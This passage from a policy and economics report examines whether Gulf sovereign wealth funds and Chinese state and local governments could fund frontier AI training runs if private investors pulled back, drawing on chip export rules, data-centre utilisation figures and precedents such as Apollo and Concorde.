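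Saudi plans are further from completion. Humain wants to build more than 6 gigawatts, and in September it was trying to raise a first $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). At Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt, 6 gigawatts would cost $180 billion, and $2.5 billion would pay for about 83 megawatts. Humain can borrow much of the rest, but only from lenders who expect the data centres to have customers. *Saudi fires up Gulf AI race with $15bn tech deals at LEAP* (Hancock, 2026) reported another $15 billion of Saudi technology deals the same month.

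| Deal | Announced or discussed | Committed | Paid or built |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE group in OpenAI's autumn round | Up to $10bn (Oct 2026) | Billions (Nov 2026) | $11bn from all investors (6 Nov 2026) |
| Humain in xAI | $3bn (Feb 2026) | $3bn | $3bn |
| MGX's AI fund | About $50bn (June 2026) | $49bn from all its investors (July 2026) | Part of it |
| Aligned Data Centers | About $40bn (Oct 2025) | About $40bn | Purchase complete, Gulf share unknown (July 2026) |
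| UAE campus | 5 GW, or $150bn at $30bn per GW (May 2025) | 1 GW, $30bn | First 0.2 GW under construction, about $6bn at the same rate |
| Humain data centres | Over 6 GW, or $180bn at the same rate | Unknown | Unknown |

The rows can't be added up, because MGX's fund may have paid for some of the other deals.

### What a Gulf state gains besides profit

In the R + S rule, S can include several benefits for a Gulf government, such as preparing its economy for a future without oil. Saudi Arabia wants AI to contribute 12% of its GDP by the end of the decade, and the UAE is aiming for 40% by 2031, according to Hancock. A data centre that barely breaks even might still be worth building if it attracts companies and helps train engineers.

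Gulf funds also invest to gain access to American technology. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for being allowed to buy Nvidia's chips, so some of its investment is in effect part of the price of the chips. The relationship also brings services. In November, Sam Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi covering uses of AI from permits to Mubadala's investments (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*).

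But the UAE can get these benefits without anyone training a larger model. It can run government services on existing models, and staying on good terms with Washington may take much less investment than the next training run costs. MGX also owns parts of three rival labs. A government might buy into all three because it expects one winner to take everything, but any investor who couldn't tell which lab would do best might do the same.

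Cheap energy is a fairly weak reason to build data centres in the Gulf. If electricity cost 3 cents less per kilowatt-hour there, a 1-gigawatt data centre running all year would save about $260 million (8.76 billion kilowatt-hours × $0.03), under 1% of what it costs to build. The power is also not readily available. The full campus could use power equal to as much as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

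Gulf funds' willingness to wait for returns matters more. A fund with a 20-year horizon might spend $100 billion now to get $300 billion in 2046, a return of about 5.6% a year, which most venture investors would refuse. Gulf funds could therefore keep funding AI somewhat longer than private investors if it turned out to be profitable but slow to pay off. They would still lose money on a $100 billion training run that brought in only $40 billion, however long they waited.

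### What the funds have been willing to pay

OpenAI's latest funding round is the best test so far of whether Gulf investors care about price. In October, OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*, reports that OpenAI presented this price as fixed, whereas a lead investor normally negotiates it. MGX was discussing an investment of up to $10 billion from a group of UAE funds.

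By 6 November OpenAI had lowered its valuation to $1.25 trillion and was seeking at most $20 billion, down from $30 billion, according to TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元*. An investor who didn't care about price could have supplied the full $30 billion on the original terms. The UAE could afford to but didn't, and it's unclear whether the Emiratis or other investors bargained the price down.

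The same round is also the closest example of Gulf investors staying when others held back. TMTPost reports that the UAE group had promised billions and would probably be the largest investor, while SoftBank and the investment firm Coatue, both existing OpenAI shareholders, were discussing only hundreds of millions each. This is weak evidence of a strategic motive, since SoftBank had already promised OpenAI so much that it may have had little left. Investors wired the first $11 billion on 6 November, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

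OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation was not obviously too high either. Deutscher puts the company's annualised revenue at $50 billion, so the investors paid about 25 times revenue. When Anthropic sold shares to the public later that month, its $1.5 trillion valuation was about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, and about 26 times after the first day's rise. Ordinary shareholders were therefore paying similar multiples, although Anthropic has been growing much faster. MGX also had good commercial reasons to favour OpenAI, since it had already invested at a valuation of $300 billion, according to *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (Nagraj, 2026).

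MGX would find it harder to ignore returns because its $49 billion fund includes money from foreign pension funds and other institutions. Abu Dhabi had never raised outside money on this scale, according to 卜. Some of what looks like Gulf state money is therefore private money under Gulf management. PYMNTS's *MGX Pursues AI Infrastructure Investments With $49 Billion Fund* reports that MGX promises these investors "disciplined investments". Any fund would promise that, but an investor who lost money on a strategic project would be unlikely to join the next fund. If Abu Dhabi wanted to pay for a training run at a loss, it would do better to use Mubadala's money or its own budget.

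Gulf funds have sometimes taken risks that looked reckless afterwards. PIF and Mubadala put large sums into SoftBank's first Vision Fund, a $93 billion fund launched in 2017 that invested heavily in WeWork, an office-rental company that later went bankrupt. Neither invested in the second Vision Fund, and SoftBank had to supply the money itself. This suggests that the two funds tolerate a lot of risk but react to losses fairly normally.

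PIF has many other projects to fund, including Neom, a desert megacity that it has had to scale back. AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds* finds that Gulf funds' domestic roles are growing. These duties could help Humain, whose data centres are in Saudi Arabia, but they leave less money for shares in American labs. Humain is also looking for $2.5 billion outside PIF, which suggests that PIF is not willing to pay for compute at any price.

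### The war with Iran

The war that began in February 2026 cut the Gulf's income. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which most of the region's oil and gas leaves. According to Harici, the World Bank expected growth in the Gulf to fall from 4.4% in 2025 to 1.3% in 2026, and the economies of Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by more than 5%. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have pipelines that avoid the strait, but Kuwait and Qatar do not.

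The five biggest-spending Gulf funds invested almost $26 billion from March to May, a faster pace than their average over the five years before the war, Fortune (2026) reports. Nearly half of all Gulf fund investment this year has gone to the United States, even though DW's *No more big spenders* (2026) reported in March that the funds might keep more of their money at home.

A fund that keeps investing while its government's income falls can probably keep investing through a bad year for AI. But the war did not test whether the funds would accept poor returns, because AI companies were becoming more valuable during it. Anthropic's valuation reached $965 billion in May. The funds may also have agreed to some of these deals before the fighting started.

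The war's financial costs may come later. A Gulf official told Reuters that "once the war is over, we will see the balance sheet" and work out how to cover the losses, and Mills, Uppal and Maccioni report that governments had already begun to review how they use their sovereign wealth. A peace deal followed in June, but shipping has remained disrupted.

The war also made the Gulf a riskier place for data centres. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and purported to show its location on a map. The Straits Times reports that the UAE now plans to spread most of the campus across the country and is considering air defences and underground buildings. The first gigawatt will probably go ahead at the original site.

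Spreading the chips across sites makes sense for serving customers, since each site can handle requests on its own. It is a serious drawback for training, because chips in a large run have to exchange data constantly, so the sites would need very fast links, as with Europe's gigafactories. Air defences also add to the cost.

### Chips by permission

A Gulf state cannot build a frontier data centre without American approval, however much it is willing to pay. The US and UAE presidents unveiled the UAE campus in May 2025, Washington approved exports of advanced chips for it that November, and the first batch arrived in May 2026, according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*.

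In July 2026 the US government stopped requiring the UAE's government, G42 and several American companies working there, including Amazon and xAI, to get licences for AI chips (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The Commerce Department cited the UAE's help in the war against Iran. MGX still has to apply, but officials promised to "favorably review" its applications, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the rule and asked for testimony on the risks to national security. MGX had earlier made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family.

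*Major US boost for UAE* (Ata) reports that the UAE is the first Arab country to receive this status, so Humain presumably still depends on licences. A later administration could also reverse the rule, a large risk for anyone building a campus that takes years to finish.

Chip licences also give Washington a way to raise money for scaling without a vote in Congress. If private investors withdrew, officials could offer chips to Gulf states that helped pay for American training runs, much as they did with Stargate. The July rule weakened Washington's bargaining position, because the UAE now has much of the access it wanted. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds it unclear what the United States got in return.

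### How long the money would last

Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute. The table shows how long various sums would cover this spending if the lab had no revenue. The three scenarios are that spending stays flat, grows 2.35-fold a year like the cost of training systems, or grows fourfold a year like Anthropic's recent compute spending.

| Source of money | Flat | 2.35-fold growth | Fourfold growth |
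|---|---|---|---|
| MGX's $49bn fund | 1.2 years | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |
| Everything Gulf funds expect to invest in 2026, $136bn | 3.4 years | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |
| A tenth of the funds' assets, $500bn | 12.5 years | 3.3 years | 2.5 years |
| All of their assets, $5tn | 125 years | 6.0 years | 4.2 years |

If its spending quadruples each year, the lab spends $40 billion in the first year, $160 billion in the second and $640 billion in the third. A tenth of the funds' assets, or $500 billion, covers the first two years and a little under half of the third. Selling everything the funds own would add less than two years. If customers covered half of the lab's costs, the $500 billion would last about half a year longer. OpenAI's chip and data-centre commitments exceeded that amount in July, at more than $665 billion, according to Deutscher.

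A single training run is easier to afford. In the earlier example, the $100 billion run has a funding gap of $60 billion, less than half of what the funds expect to invest in total this year. They could cover it if their governments wanted the result badly enough. The trillion-dollar run has a gap of $940 billion, nearly a fifth of the funds' total assets, and no Gulf government has shown any sign of valuing a bigger model that highly.

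The funds would also be poorer after an AI crash, since they own shares in the labs and in other technology companies. They might still be among the few investors with cash. Wael Younan of the asset manager TCW told Semafor that Gulf funds had the liquidity to buy what others must sell. If the funds bought data centres after a crash, as they bought Aligned during the boom, they could rent them cheaply to labs, but those data centres would only support training runs of about today's size.

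## Chinese state and local-government money

Gulf funds have mostly invested in AI on the same terms as other investors, while Chinese governments have often accepted much worse terms, putting money into data centres and chip factories that failed and then paying for more. They could therefore plausibly keep investing if private returns collapsed. But most of their money goes into buildings, electricity and chips, and private companies have paid for most of the training behind China's best models.

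### Where the money comes from

Chinese state money comes from many bodies, and the one that decides is not always the one that pays for a mistake.

| Channel | Who decides | Who bears a loss |
|---|---|---|
| National chip and AI funds | Central ministries and the funds' managers | The finance ministry, state banks and other state investors |
| State banks | Bank managers, following central priorities | The banks, and in the end depositors and taxpayers |
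| State telecom companies | Managers whom the Communist Party appoints | The state as main owner, and smaller shareholders |
| "East Data, West Computing" | Central planners choose the regions, local officials the projects | Whoever owns the data centre, often a local government |
| City and provincial guidance funds | Local officials | Local budgets |
| Compute vouchers | City governments | City budgets |
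| Discounted electricity | Provinces and cities | Local budgets or other electricity users |

China's main national chip fund is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund. Its third phase began in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about $48 billion, from the finance ministry, six large state banks and other state investors. The fund buys shares in companies that make chips or chip-making equipment, so it may eventually increase the supply of chips to Chinese labs, but it does not pay the labs to train models. A national AI fund followed in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan, less than half the price of one frontier training system in 2026.

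In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China offered the AI industry at least 1 trillion yuan of financing over five years. Borrowers have to repay loans, so the subsidy is much smaller than the amount offered. If the bank lent the full trillion at one percentage point below the market rate, the subsidy would be 10 billion yuan a year, plus any loans that borrowers failed to repay.

Among the state telecom companies, China Mobile has published the clearest plan. It intends to spend more than 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) on AI computing in 2027, out of total procurement of more than 500 billion yuan, according to Li's *China Mobile's US$75 billion 2027 procurement plan signals a seismic shift* (2026). Caixin's *中国移动：2027年算力投资1000亿元 投入7个吉瓦级数据中心* (2026) reports that the company will build two more gigawatt-scale data centres this year and three more next year, for a total of seven. At Stargate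 UAE's cost per gigawatt, three gigawatts would cost $90 billion, far more than the planned $15 billion. China Mobile is probably counting the power each site could eventually use, and will add chips over several years or let customers bring their own.

China Mobile can afford this investment. It made a profit of 78.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Telecompaper's *China Mobile H1 profit drops 6% despite boom in AI*. Its revenue from AI data centres rose almost sixfold over the year, while its spending on the computing network rose 71%, according to 中财网's *中国移动算力服务爆发式增长 资本开支加速向AI倾斜* (2026). So the company has commercial reasons to build, and state ownership alone does not make its investment a subsidy.

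Beijing may add much more. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in June 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres. The plan would average $59 billion a year, about 8% of what the four American hyperscalers are on course to invest in 2026. China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the network, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology.

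Reports differ on who would pay. Pires (2026), in *China planeia avançar com 295 mil milhões para construção de centros*, also citing Bloomberg, says the central government would pay most of it by issuing debt. A month later, The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026), about a wider infrastructure programme that includes computing, said companies were expected to make most of the investment in computing. The two accounts may be compatible, since China Mobile is also a company. But if Beijing borrows the money, the central budget would bear any loss, whereas a telecom company would have to explain a loss to its shareholders.

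Through "East Data, West Computing", the central government directs other people's money instead of supplying its own. Since about 2021 it has encouraged companies to process data from the rich eastern cities in western provinces, which have more space and cheaper power. Damien Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, finds that the largest clusters are in the regions that waste the most solar and wind power. He thinks Beijing now wants data centres to use up that surplus. Doing so benefits the state, and this benefit belongs in S in the R + S rule. But it gives the state no reason to want a larger model, because a data centre that serves old models uses surplus power just as well.

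Local governments invest through guidance funds. A city contributes some capital, hopes that banks, state companies and private investors will add more, and buys shares in businesses that often agree to open a factory or office there. By the end of 2024 China had more than 2,000 government guidance funds across all industries, with a combined target of over 12 trillion yuan, though they had raised much less. Local governments also back data centres directly. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a 100 billion yuan computing park that the authorities plan for a barren island at Shatian, a small town in Guangdong.

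Compute vouchers cover part of a company's bill for renting chips. A start-up that rents 10 million yuan of compute with a 40% voucher pays 6 million, and the city pays the data centre the other 4 million. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of these vouchers in 2025, and Shenzhen promised up to 500 million a year. Shenzhen's full annual sum would cover about 4% of the rent for one training run on a 2026-class system. Vouchers help small companies adapt models, and they also bring customers to data centres that would otherwise stand empty.

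Electricity discounts are worth more, at least to large sites. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia cut power bills by up to half for large facilities that use domestic chips. If the full price is 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a 50% discount would save a one-gigawatt data centre running all year about 1.75 billion yuan, or $260 million. But Chinese chips generally need more electricity for the same work. If they need 50% more, their half-price bill is still three quarters of the full-price bill for Nvidia chips. The discount therefore mainly helps Chinese chip makers compete with Nvidia, and does little to make training runs cheaper.

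### Why local governments accept losses

The Communist Party promotes local officials partly for economic growth and for meeting national priorities. The 2023 *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, issued by the industry ministry (MIIT) and other agencies, set yearly computing targets up to 2025. An official who builds a data centre adds to local investment immediately. Customers may take years to arrive, and by then the official has often moved to another post.

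Local leaders also treated AI infrastructure as the next form of stimulus when property declined, according to Wccftech's *Has the AI data center bubble popped in China*. This motive did not depend on interest in AGI.

A city can also gain from an investment that loses money for its fund, if the company brings jobs, taxes and suppliers. Other cities want to copy Hefei, the capital of Anhui province. In 2020 its state investors agreed to put 7 billion yuan into Nio, an electric-car maker that was running out of cash, and Nio moved its Chinese headquarters there. Hefei also provided much of the early money for the memory-chip maker ChangXin. ChangXin went public in July 2026 and became the most valuable company on China's domestic stock market, according to Global Times' *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026).

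Guizhou has gained less from its spending. The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026) cites a Taiwanese research institute, which found that the province's economy grew by an average of 7.4% a year over the past decade while its wage growth was the second lowest in the country. Data centres employ few people once they are open. Still, residents who spoke to reporters in July were pleased with the new roads and said people could now find work nearby.

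State ownership makes failure easier to postpone. If a data centre cannot repay a loan of 1 billion yuan, a state bank can lend it the money to repay. If the bank keeps lending enough to cover the debt and 3% annual interest, the centre will owe 1.34 billion yuan after ten years without having defaulted. As Michael Pettis of Carnegie China argues, Beijing can prevent defaults this way, but somebody still has to absorb the loss.

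Central policy also allows for some failure. In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told officials not to judge government funds only on one project or one year's results. This is sensible for venture investing, where a few successes have to pay for many failures, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a fund with weak results is being patient or investing badly.

### Idle data centres

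The clearest evidence that local governments built data centres without enough customers comes from 2023 to 2025. The research firm IDC counted more than 200 AI data-centre projects in 81 cities between 2022 and 2024, according to Xataka On's *The AI Infrastructure Boom Is Starting to Crack*. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* gives a wider count of more than 500 announced projects, at least 150 of them finished by the end of 2024. Data Center Knowledge's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* cites Chinese investigations that blamed inflated demand forecasts and operators who lacked the skills for complex AI work.

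The published utilisation figures vary enormously, partly because they measure different things:

- Less than 5%. This figure, in The Star's *Tech war* (2024), comes from a state research centre. It covers ordinary processors in privately held servers, so it says almost nothing about AI chips.
- About 20%. TechRadar, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that according to Chinese publications up to 80% of new computing capacity was idle.
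- 20% to 30%. TechRadar's *Like with EVs, China could flood its domestic market* gave this range for many data centres in July 2025.
- 71.4%. The industry ministry reported this average for computing facilities across the country in June 2026, according to Global Times.
- More than 90%. China Mobile reported this for its own AI computing in the first half of 2026.

"Utilisation" can mean the share of chips that customers have rented, the share of time the chips are working, or their output as a share of the maximum. Suppose a centre has 1,000 chips and rents out 700, which customers use 60% of the time at 40% of full speed. It could report utilisation of 70%, 42% or 17%. The ministry did not define the term when it reported 71.4%, and a ministry that promotes data centres would naturally prefer a generous definition.

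Even so, demand has probably risen a great deal. China's AI computing capacity grew by 177% in the year to June 2026, to 2,185 exaFLOPS (billion billion operations per second). If customers had used all the capacity in June 2025 and 71.4% of it a year later, the amount in use would still have almost doubled. This assumes that the ministry's average also holds for AI chips. Many older centres could still have failed to find customers, because busy new ones could account for the growth.

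Small size is another problem. A mountain data centre at Lichuan in Hubei, one of the success stories in Global Times, is more than 80% full, but its capacity of 150 petaFLOPS (million billion operations per second) is roughly that of 150 H100 chips. Jiashan, a county near Shanghai, is building a much larger 5-billion-yuan centre for training AI models. Based on the capacity that Chen reports, the completed centre will match about 30,000 H100s, only about 3% of a frontier training system in 2026.

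The Chinese government hopes to fill empty data centres by connecting them. In 2025, authorities were planning to link the country's data centres and sell their spare compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation spanning network to sell surplus data center compute*. *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (朱, 2026) reports that by September 2026 more than 70 fast links connected the main computing hubs with other regions. These links help a company in Shanghai rent idle chips in Guizhou, but they do not let hundreds of small centres with different chips work as a single centre that can train a frontier model.

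### Solar panels, electric cars and chips

China has wasted money on industrial policy before and still ended up with strong industries. Local governments spent heavily on solar panels in the 2000s. In 2013 the main subsidiary of Suntech, which had recently been the world's largest panel maker, went bankrupt. Chinese factories now make more than 80% of the world's panels, and in March 2026 they exported a record 68 gigawatts of them, more than Spain's total installed solar capacity, according to Ma. The factories have far more capacity than they need, and the industry has been losing money again.

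Electric cars followed a similar path. Scott Kennedy of CSIS estimates that Chinese government support for them totalled about $231 billion between 2009 and 2023, not much less than the 2 trillion yuan now under discussion for data centres. Many car makers failed anyway, but BYD survived and sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla in 2025.

State and local funding has a worse record in chips, though it has had some successes. Wuhan Hongxin, founded in 2017, planned to invest 128 billion yuan in advanced chips but ran out of money before producing any commercially. The local government took over the company and dismissed the staff in 2021. ChangXin also depended on a city's money, and it succeeded after several years.

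These examples suggest that Chinese governments can keep paying through a long period of losses. They give less reason to think that the losses will produce anything lasting in AI. A failed solar company leaves behind engineers, suppliers and production methods that a competitor can use. A failed data centre leaves a useful building and power connection, but its chips lose value quickly. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before, chips that sit unused for three years lose about 64% of their value, although a shortage can keep old chips expensive. Losses on chip factories probably leave more behind than losses on data centres.

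### What could stop local governments from paying

Local governments now have less to spend. Their income from land sales fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024. Around the start of 2024, Beijing restricted new government investment in 12 heavily indebted provinces and regions. They included Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, all of which Beijing had chosen as western hubs for "East Data, West Computing".

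Central leaders have also tried to stop provinces from copying one another. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. In its January 2025 fund guidelines, the State Council told local governments not to create funds just to attract companies from elsewhere. Since August 2024 national rules have restricted special subsidies and tax breaks for chosen companies, and auditors have criticised cities for offering them. Officials can also remain responsible for illegal borrowing after they leave their posts, which gives them some reason to consider its long-term effects.

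These orders have not ended the rush. Chen found a nationwide scramble for data centres in July 2026, with small towns competing against big cities. An official may receive orders both to reduce debt and to support AI, and can usually justify a new data centre as support for AI.

If local governments run out of money, the central government could borrow in their place. The draft plan for a national network might provide for this. It would also give central planners more say over where the chips go, so they could concentrate them in a few large sites. The central government therefore matters more than the provinces to whether China could pay for frontier training after private investors stop.

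### Who pays for frontier training now

China's best-known AI labs were funded mostly by private money. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded, paid for DeepSeek's early models. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and DeepSeek valued the chip time at $5.6 million, excluding research and earlier experiments. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, raised money from venture capital firms and from technology companies such as Alibaba, which had invested about $800 million by 2024.

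Alibaba can fund AI infrastructure from the profits of its shopping and cloud businesses. In February 2025 it promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about 127 billion yuan a year. That is more than China Mobile plans to spend on AI computing in 2027. Alibaba expects customers to pay for the infrastructure, so it would presumably invest less if they stopped paying.

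The lab Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, has taken more state money. In March 2025, investors backed by Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu agreed to invest a total of 1.8 billion yuan. This is the closest local governments have come to paying for frontier training, but it is only about 1% of the price of a 2026-class training system. Z.AI sold shares in Hong Kong less than a year later, so it did not have to depend on cities to fund its next model.

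The state may help the other labs indirectly. According to Ma, Goldman Sachs estimates that the top American hyperscalers spent about eight times as much on AI infrastructure as the four largest Chinese companies. He suggests that Chinese companies may have spent less partly because they can rent from state-backed data centres. If those centres charge less than their full cost, a local government is paying for part of the training without appearing among the lab's investors. Nobody has published good figures on the size of such subsidies.

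If private investors withdrew, this arrangement could become more direct. A state telecom company could reserve a large data centre for one lab and charge little or nothing. China Mobile's AI budget for 2027 would pay for more than half of a 2026-class training system at Nvidia's prices, but the company could not legally buy that system in China.

### Chips that money cannot buy

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy slightly by having officials judge requests to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of normally refusing them. Chinese labs could use newer chips by renting them in data centres abroad, because the chips never entered China.

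A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to close this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it gives "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The limit is 12 million points of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and

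12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

DeepSeek trained V3, a model famous for being cheap, on almost three times as many chips of similar speed. A frontier training system in 2026 has hundreds of thousands of faster chips. Labs cannot easily avoid the limit by splitting a run between sites, because the rule counts the combined compute of data centres that work together over a network. Sites that already exceed the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, or they may face restrictions on future chips.

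Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The estimate would make sense if roughly half of Moonshot's compute were abroad, since a lab that lost half its compute would need about twice as long for the same work. It comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter and describes a complete cut-off that has not happened yet. The delay may be shorter if Washington grants licences.

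The same report shows that compute is not the only obstacle. Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date partly because American labs have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The new chip rule could delay the release until 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times its size. Better methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips, though a rival with more chips can use the same methods.

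A large grant would not solve Moonshot's problem. The Business Times gives a recent rental price of $7.19 an hour for Nvidia's B300, so renting 10,000 of them for 100 days would cost about $173 million. Alibaba or a city like Hangzhou could afford that. But a data centre with that many chips would exceed the American limit dozens of times over, and its owner might choose to serve American customers rather than risk losing access to new chips. Some Asian data centres are already approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones.

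State money can buy more domestic chips, but only as fast as Chinese factories can make them. The Big Fund may therefore do more for Chinese AI training in the long run than a direct grant to a lab. Guaranteed orders from the telecom companies would also help the chip makers.

A crash in American AI spending would change the supply of chips more than any Chinese fund could. Nvidia would have unsold chips and would press the US government to allow their sale to China. If the government agreed, Chinese state money could fund larger training runs. If it refused, idle Nvidia chips could pile up in the United States while state-funded Chinese labs waited for chips from Huawei.

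## Earlier technology races that outlasted their commercial case

Before China, other states also kept funding costly technologies that had no commercial return or had failed commercially, and the first four programmes below are examples. For each, it helps to know why the state paid, what share of the economy the programme took, how long the funding lasted and what ended it. The Superconducting Super Collider also had no commercial return, but it is an example of a state giving up, because Congress cancelled it in 1993.

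### The Manhattan Project and the arsenal that followed

In 1939, scientists warned that Germany might be building an atomic bomb, and in January 1942 President Roosevelt secretly approved an American one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the original cost estimate for 1942 to 1944 at about $148 million. By 1946 the project had cost $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars and roughly $33 billion today. In its peak year it took 0.4% of GDP and 1% of federal spending. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding for the project, though they knew almost nothing about it. This was possible partly because the bomb was a small part of an enormous war budget.

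Germany surrendered before the Manhattan Project's first bomb test in July 1945, and Japan surrendered in August, days after the second atomic bombing, but spending on the project continued. The Congressional Research Service dates the spending peak to 1946, but its percentages fit 1945 better. It puts the peak at 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP, which implies that the government was spending about 40% of GDP. Federal spending was about that high in 1945 but fell to about a quarter of GDP in 1946.

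The decades after the war provide better evidence. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project in 1946, and the wartime sites later passed to the Department of Energy, which now runs the Genesis Mission. The American stockpile grew to about 31,000 warheads in 1967. Federal non-weapons research on nuclear energy cost another $51.6 billion in 2016 dollars between 1948 and 1977, according to a later Congressional Research Service report. That is about twice the cost of the Manhattan Project.

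The Soviet Union had replaced Germany as the United States' rival, and it tested its own atomic bomb in 1949. The first goal had been a working weapon. After that, the race had no fixed end point, because the number of warheads that seemed sufficient depended on how many the other side had. The United States still pays to maintain and replace its warheads.

### Apollo

In April 1961, the month the Soviet Union put the first person into space, President Kennedy asked whether the United States had "a chance of beating the Soviets" to the Moon. According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, he wanted a space programme with dramatic results that the country could win. National prestige was the main motive, and everyone would see who won.

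NASA put the cost of Apollo from 1960 to 1973 at $19.4 billion, a figure the Congressional Research Service also uses. The Planetary Society's estimate is $25.8 billion because it includes more of the buildings, salaries and overheads. The Society converts this to $309 billion in 2025 dollars using a NASA price index for aerospace projects. Adjusted for general inflation instead, the total would be a little under $200 billion.

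Apollo took 0.4% of GDP at its peak in 1966, about half of NASA's total share. Its budget then fell for three years before anyone landed on the Moon. The fall was partly normal, since designing and building new rockets costs more than flying them. But NASA found no new programme of similar size to replace Apollo, and its total budget fell too. After six landings, the last in December 1972, NASA told Congress that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and asked for no more Apollo funding.

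The clear goal that had helped raise money for Apollo also gave Congress a good moment to stop once the race to the Moon was over. NASA's other goals for the program, including lasting preeminence in space and learning to work on the Moon, could have justified many more flights.

Artemis, the current American program to return to the Moon, has received much less money than Apollo. In *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, Dreier (2026) estimates that Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to its first landing, and projects $105 billion for Artemis. He attributes the difference to urgency. The Artemis figure somewhat understates the program's cost because it starts in 2017 and leaves out years of earlier work on the rocket and capsule.

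### Concorde

Concorde is the closest precedent for a training run that investors have refused to fund. Its supporters expected it to sell, and the British and French governments kept funding it after it was obvious that it wouldn't.

*Concorde* (Owen, 2002) combines a history based on British Cabinet papers with a 1998 discussion among people who had worked on the aircraft. In 1959 a committee of officials and aircraft makers recommended a supersonic airliner, expecting development to cost £75 million to £95 million and the market to be 150 to 500 aircraft. By November 1962 the estimated cost was £150 million to £170 million, to be shared with France. Henry Brooke, a Treasury minister, worried that neither the manufacturers nor the state airline, BOAC, would risk their own money. Nick Gardner, who later prepared the official cost estimates, said that no economic appraisal had ever shown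 any chance of recovering the development cost.

The Cabinet went ahead anyway. Peter Baldwin, an official who was in the room, recalled Prime Minister Macmillan settling the question by saying he would not let President de Gaulle do it alone. Ministers also wanted closer ties with Europe and a strong aircraft industry to compete with America's. *A Treaty too Far?* (Johnman and Lynch, 2002) concludes that political and technological motives outweighed economic ones in both countries.

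The two governments then made it very hard to withdraw. Their treaty, reproduced in Heritage Concorde's *1962 Concorde Treaty* (1962), has seven short articles. It divides the work, spending and proceeds equally, but does not say how either side could leave. The omission was apparently deliberate. Peter Thorneycroft, who had done most of the negotiating, told an aide that you cannot begin something so big with the French by assuming you will stop. Government lawyers heard a different explanation, that the French usually backed out. Tony Benn, later the minister in charge, also attributed the omission to British distrust of the French, according to FlightGlobal.

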